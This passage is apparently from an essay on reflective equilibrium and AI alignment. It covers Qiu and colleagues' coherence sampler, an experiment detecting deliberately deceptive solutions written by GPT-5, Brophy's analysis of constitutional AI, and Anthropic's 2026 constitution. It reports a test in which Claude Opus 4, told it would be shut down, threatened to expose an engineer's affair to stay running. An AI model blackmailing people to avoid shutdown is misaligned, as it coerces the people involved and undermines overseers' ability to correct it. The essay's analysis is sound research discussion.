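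The theorem holds only if δ is so small that log₂(1/δ) is much larger than the average number of bits the prior needs to describe a set of answers from Q. If the prior needs 100 bits, log₂(1/δ) might have to be 1,000. The first square root is then above 1 unless N exceeds 2,000, so with fewer labelled answers the theorem guarantees almost nothing. Qiu and colleagues stress that the theorem concerns the worst case, that maximising a lower bound doesn't make a method the best in practice, and that they haven't compared their method with its rivals.

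In the theorem, "accuracy" means agreement with the source of the labelled answers. If people supplied the labels, accurate moral answers are the ones those people would have given. The theorem therefore gives no assurance that this kind of reflection would correct a mistake they all shared.

The experiments were small, and Qiu and colleagues call them preliminary. In one, they used a model with a billion parameters and 100 school mathematics problems, and repeated the run 100 times with different problems. Accuracy rose on average from 24.9 per cent to 35.6 per cent over 40 rounds. The average peak was 45.9 per cent, but a user without the correct answers would not know when to stop the process. On 200 problems the sampler had not seen, accuracy rose from about 30 to 40 per cent. Qiu and colleagues had to mix in samples from the original model, because otherwise the process sometimes collapsed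 into a narrow set of coherent but poor answers.

In another experiment, OpenAI's GPT-5 wrote honest solutions to groups of about five related mathematics problems, along with solutions meant to be wrong but convincing. A small model, with 0.6 billion parameters, then scored them. It gave the deceptive solutions higher probabilities when it rated solutions one at a time, but the honest ones scored higher when Qiu and colleagues measured how much each group's solutions supported one another. The small model could therefore detect deception in work that it could not judge directly. However, GPT-5 wrote the false solutions on request, and the method might do worse against a model trained to deceive.

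A third experiment, in an appendix, is more worrying for anyone who wants to apply the technique to values. The sampler worked on answers by the model Claude 3.5 Haiku to twelve science questions and four emotional ones, such as one from a person who had just lost a job. Over 2,048 rounds the scientific answers drifted towards the emotional ones, which hardly moved. By the end, the model described photosynthesis as "a sacred invitation to explore the remarkable, infinite creativity of biochemical becoming". Qiu and colleagues chose this set-up because it showed the effect most clearly. Still, the style of the four emotional answers displaced that of the twelve scientific ones, although there was no contradiction between them to resolve. If moral answers behaved the same way, a model might come to treat fairness among strangers as it treats loyalty among friends merely because uniform answers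 are easier to predict.

### Would old text favour old concepts?

If the prior comes from past writing, the definition of coherence implies an advantage for concepts people have already used. Suppose a model answers a series of related moral questions. If it uses an established concept throughout, each answer has a probability of 0.9 given the ones before it. If it uses a new concept, the first answer has a probability of only 0.01, since almost nobody has written that way, but each later answer has a probability of 0.95 because the new concept makes the cases easier to connect. For ten questions, the old concept has a coherence of −1.5 and the new one −7.3. The new concept scores higher only if there are at least 85 questions.

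On these figures the prior delays a new concept but doesn't exclude it, which is roughly how Elgin's presumption in favour of existing commitments works. The sampler lengthens the delay because it changes one answer at a time. While 84 other answers still use the old concept, a single answer that uses the new one will look like a mistake, and the sampler will probably change it back the next time it picks that question. A model could avoid this by revising many answers together, as a person does when she tries out a whole new theory.

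Qiu and colleagues consider a related objection, that their method might settle on something coherent but false, such as a conspiracy theory. They reply that the prior contains so much knowledge that most such theories score badly, and that ideologies tend to fail when new observations come in. Their example is the moral defence of slavery, which they say people recognised as incoherent with the idea of universal human rights. They add that the method may converge on a falsehood unless the true set of answers is more probable under the prior than an average set drawn from it. A model trained on recent text may well meet this condition after an ordinary discovery, but it is least likely to do so after a discovery that requires a concept nobody has used before.

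The example of slavery also shows that the prior depends on what people have already written. A prior drawn from a society where nearly everyone defended slavery and few had written about universal rights would have given the defence of slavery a high score. Someone had to think of the idea of rights, and then enough people had to write about it, before it could affect the prior.

These models have one advantage over the earlier formal model, which has a fixed pool of sentences. A language model can output any text, including text that introduces a word or redefines an old one. The inquisitor's model could at least output a new idea of grave harm, even if it initially gave the idea a low probability.

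### Wide reflective equilibrium as a training procedure

Qiu and colleagues let every answer change, but they don't treat principles and background theories differently from other answers. *Wide Reflective Equilibrium in LLM Alignment* (Brophy 2025) keeps these apart. Matthew Brophy, whose dissertation compared the coherent racist with the coherent non-racist, applies the method to the training of large language models. He focuses mainly on *constitutional AI*, a technique developed by Anthropic. Developers write a list of principles, called a constitution, and the model criticises and revises its own answers using them. The developers then train the model on the revised answers, and afterwards on comparisons in which an AI judges which of two answers fits the constitution better.

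| Part of the method | What Brophy compares it with |
|---|---|
| Initial judgments | The mass of unfiltered text on which a model first trains |
| Considered judgments | Selected example answers, people's rankings of answers, first drafts of principles |
| Principles | The constitution, the objectives used to reward the model, its resulting habits |
| Background theories | Ethical theories, law, psychology, data on AI's effects, but also constitutions and instructions to the model |
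| Adjustment | Repeated rounds of training, criticism and testing |

The constitution appears in three rows, which makes Daniels's independence constraint hard to satisfy. A document cannot give itself independent support when it is both the principle under examination and part of the background theory. Law and psychology can provide that support, but only if the constitution can be revised in light of them. Brophy sees the lack of such revision as the main gap. Constitutional AI, as he describes it, uses the principles to correct the model's answers but never revises the principles in response.

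Brophy suggests two mechanisms to close the gap. The first is a *procedural coherence score*. Software would look for contradictions between a model's moral judgments, its constitution and wider ethical frameworks, and track the score over time. Classifiers trained on particular theories, such as Rawls's account of fairness, could contribute to it. Brophy warns that such a score may oversimplify the theories, and that forcing rival theories to agree may make the alignment superficial. He therefore suggests treating rival systems, such as utilitarian and duty-based ones, as separate equilibria. The second mechanism is a *constitutional revision module*, which would start a review of the constitution, under human oversight, when the same incoherence keeps recurring.

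Brophy has tested neither, and it is not clear that the score would detect a change of ontology. If the inquisitor's constitution forbade leading people into hell, and he stopped believing in hell, none of his judgments would contradict that principle. The score would stay high even though the principle concerned something he no longer believed existed.

A score also can't settle whether the principle or the judgment should be revised. Brophy discusses a test in which Anthropic told its model Claude Opus 4 that it was about to be shut down, and gave it information about a fictional engineer's affair. In some runs the model threatened to reveal the affair unless the engineer kept it running. That conflicts with its instructions to avoid harm, but nobody would respond by permitting blackmail. The reviewers have to know already which side to trust, and they can't learn that from the model's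 behaviour.

Brophy himself lists several ways in which the comparison breaks down:

- Language models, in his view, have no consciousness or emotions, so their "judgments" are outputs and not beliefs.
- Nobody can see clearly how a model reaches an answer, and the explanations it gives may be invented afterwards.
- Developers mostly want safe behaviour, whereas the method is supposed to justify moral beliefs.
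- The model did not choose its ends, and developers supply its constitution instead of deriving it from independent inquiry.
- A single constitution, or feedback from a narrow group, may reflect one culture's outlook.
- The resemblance does not show that developers consciously imitated reflective equilibrium, though Brophy thinks it may point to a deeper logic common to human deliberation and AI alignment.

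He concludes that the designers do the reflecting and that a model's equilibrium is only a functional simulation. On this view, an AI system could not use the method, though the people who train it could.

More recent techniques have given models a larger part in applying principles but not in changing them. *Reflect* (2026) describes a technique in which a model answers a question, checks its answer against a written constitution, and then criticises and revises it, without further training. Developers can also use the original and revised answers as training material. *Alignment with Reflect-Reasoning* (2026) contains prompts in which the model first decides whether to keep or revise an answer, and then asks which principles the answer could serve better. In both procedures the model revises its answers to fit a fixed constitution, whereas the method Rawls described also involves revising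 principles to fit judgments.

*The relationship between professional and general ethics in generative AI* (2026) accepts reflective equilibrium as a useful analogy for how training reconciles competing moral aims, but denies that optimisation amounts to it. An optimiser pursues an objective that someone has specified, while a person seeking equilibrium may revise her aims. The paper also describes reflective equilibrium as a compromise between demands in a hierarchy, such as professional and general ethics. That description fits some AI systems better than it fits Daniels's account, which gives no class of beliefs permanent priority.

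### A model that is asked to endorse its values

In January 2026 Anthropic replaced its list of principles with a long constitution that explains why Claude, its family of models, should act in certain ways. In it, Anthropic writes that it hopes Claude can reach a kind of "reflective equilibrium" about its core values, endorsing them after careful reflection while continuing to explore its own views. Claude is supposed to consider Anthropic's reasons and may disagree with them, which gives it a role that Brophy found missing.

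The method's role in revising Claude's values is limited because the constitution asks Claude to prioritize not undermining appropriate human oversight, and Anthropic does not want this priority to depend on Claude accepting the argument for it. Scanlon would object to exempting a commitment from reflection in this way, and even Rawls's provisional fixed points remain open to revision.

But there is a good reason to exempt a model's commitment to human oversight from its own revision. Training is imperfect, and a model may have acquired bad values without anyone noticing, including the model. Careful reflection might only make those values more coherent, as with Kelly and McGrath's random killer. Street's point about contaminated tools also applies, because the model would use some products of its training to correct others. Human oversight provides a check from outside the model. The drawback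 is that a model with better values than its overseers could argue for them but not act on them against the overseers' wishes. Anthropic could still revise the commitment to oversight, even though the model must treat it as fixed.

Anthropic can ask its models whether they endorse the constitution, but it accepts that their endorsement is not strong evidence that the text is right, because it trains them on that text. Disagreement may be more useful. Suppose there is a 10 per cent chance that a passage is seriously mistaken, and that a trained model would object to it 20 per cent of the time if the passage is mistaken and 2 per cent of the time if it isn't. If the model endorses the passage, the chance of a mistake falls only to about 8 per cent. If it objects, the chance rises to about 53 per cent.

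These figures are invented, but the asymmetry holds whenever training makes endorsement likely in either case. It would disappear if models objected at random, so developers would need to check that an objection recurs when they rephrase the question and that the model can give a reason for it. They could also show the same passage to models that were never trained on the constitution, but those models would have learned from much of the same human writing, so their agreement would not be independent support either.
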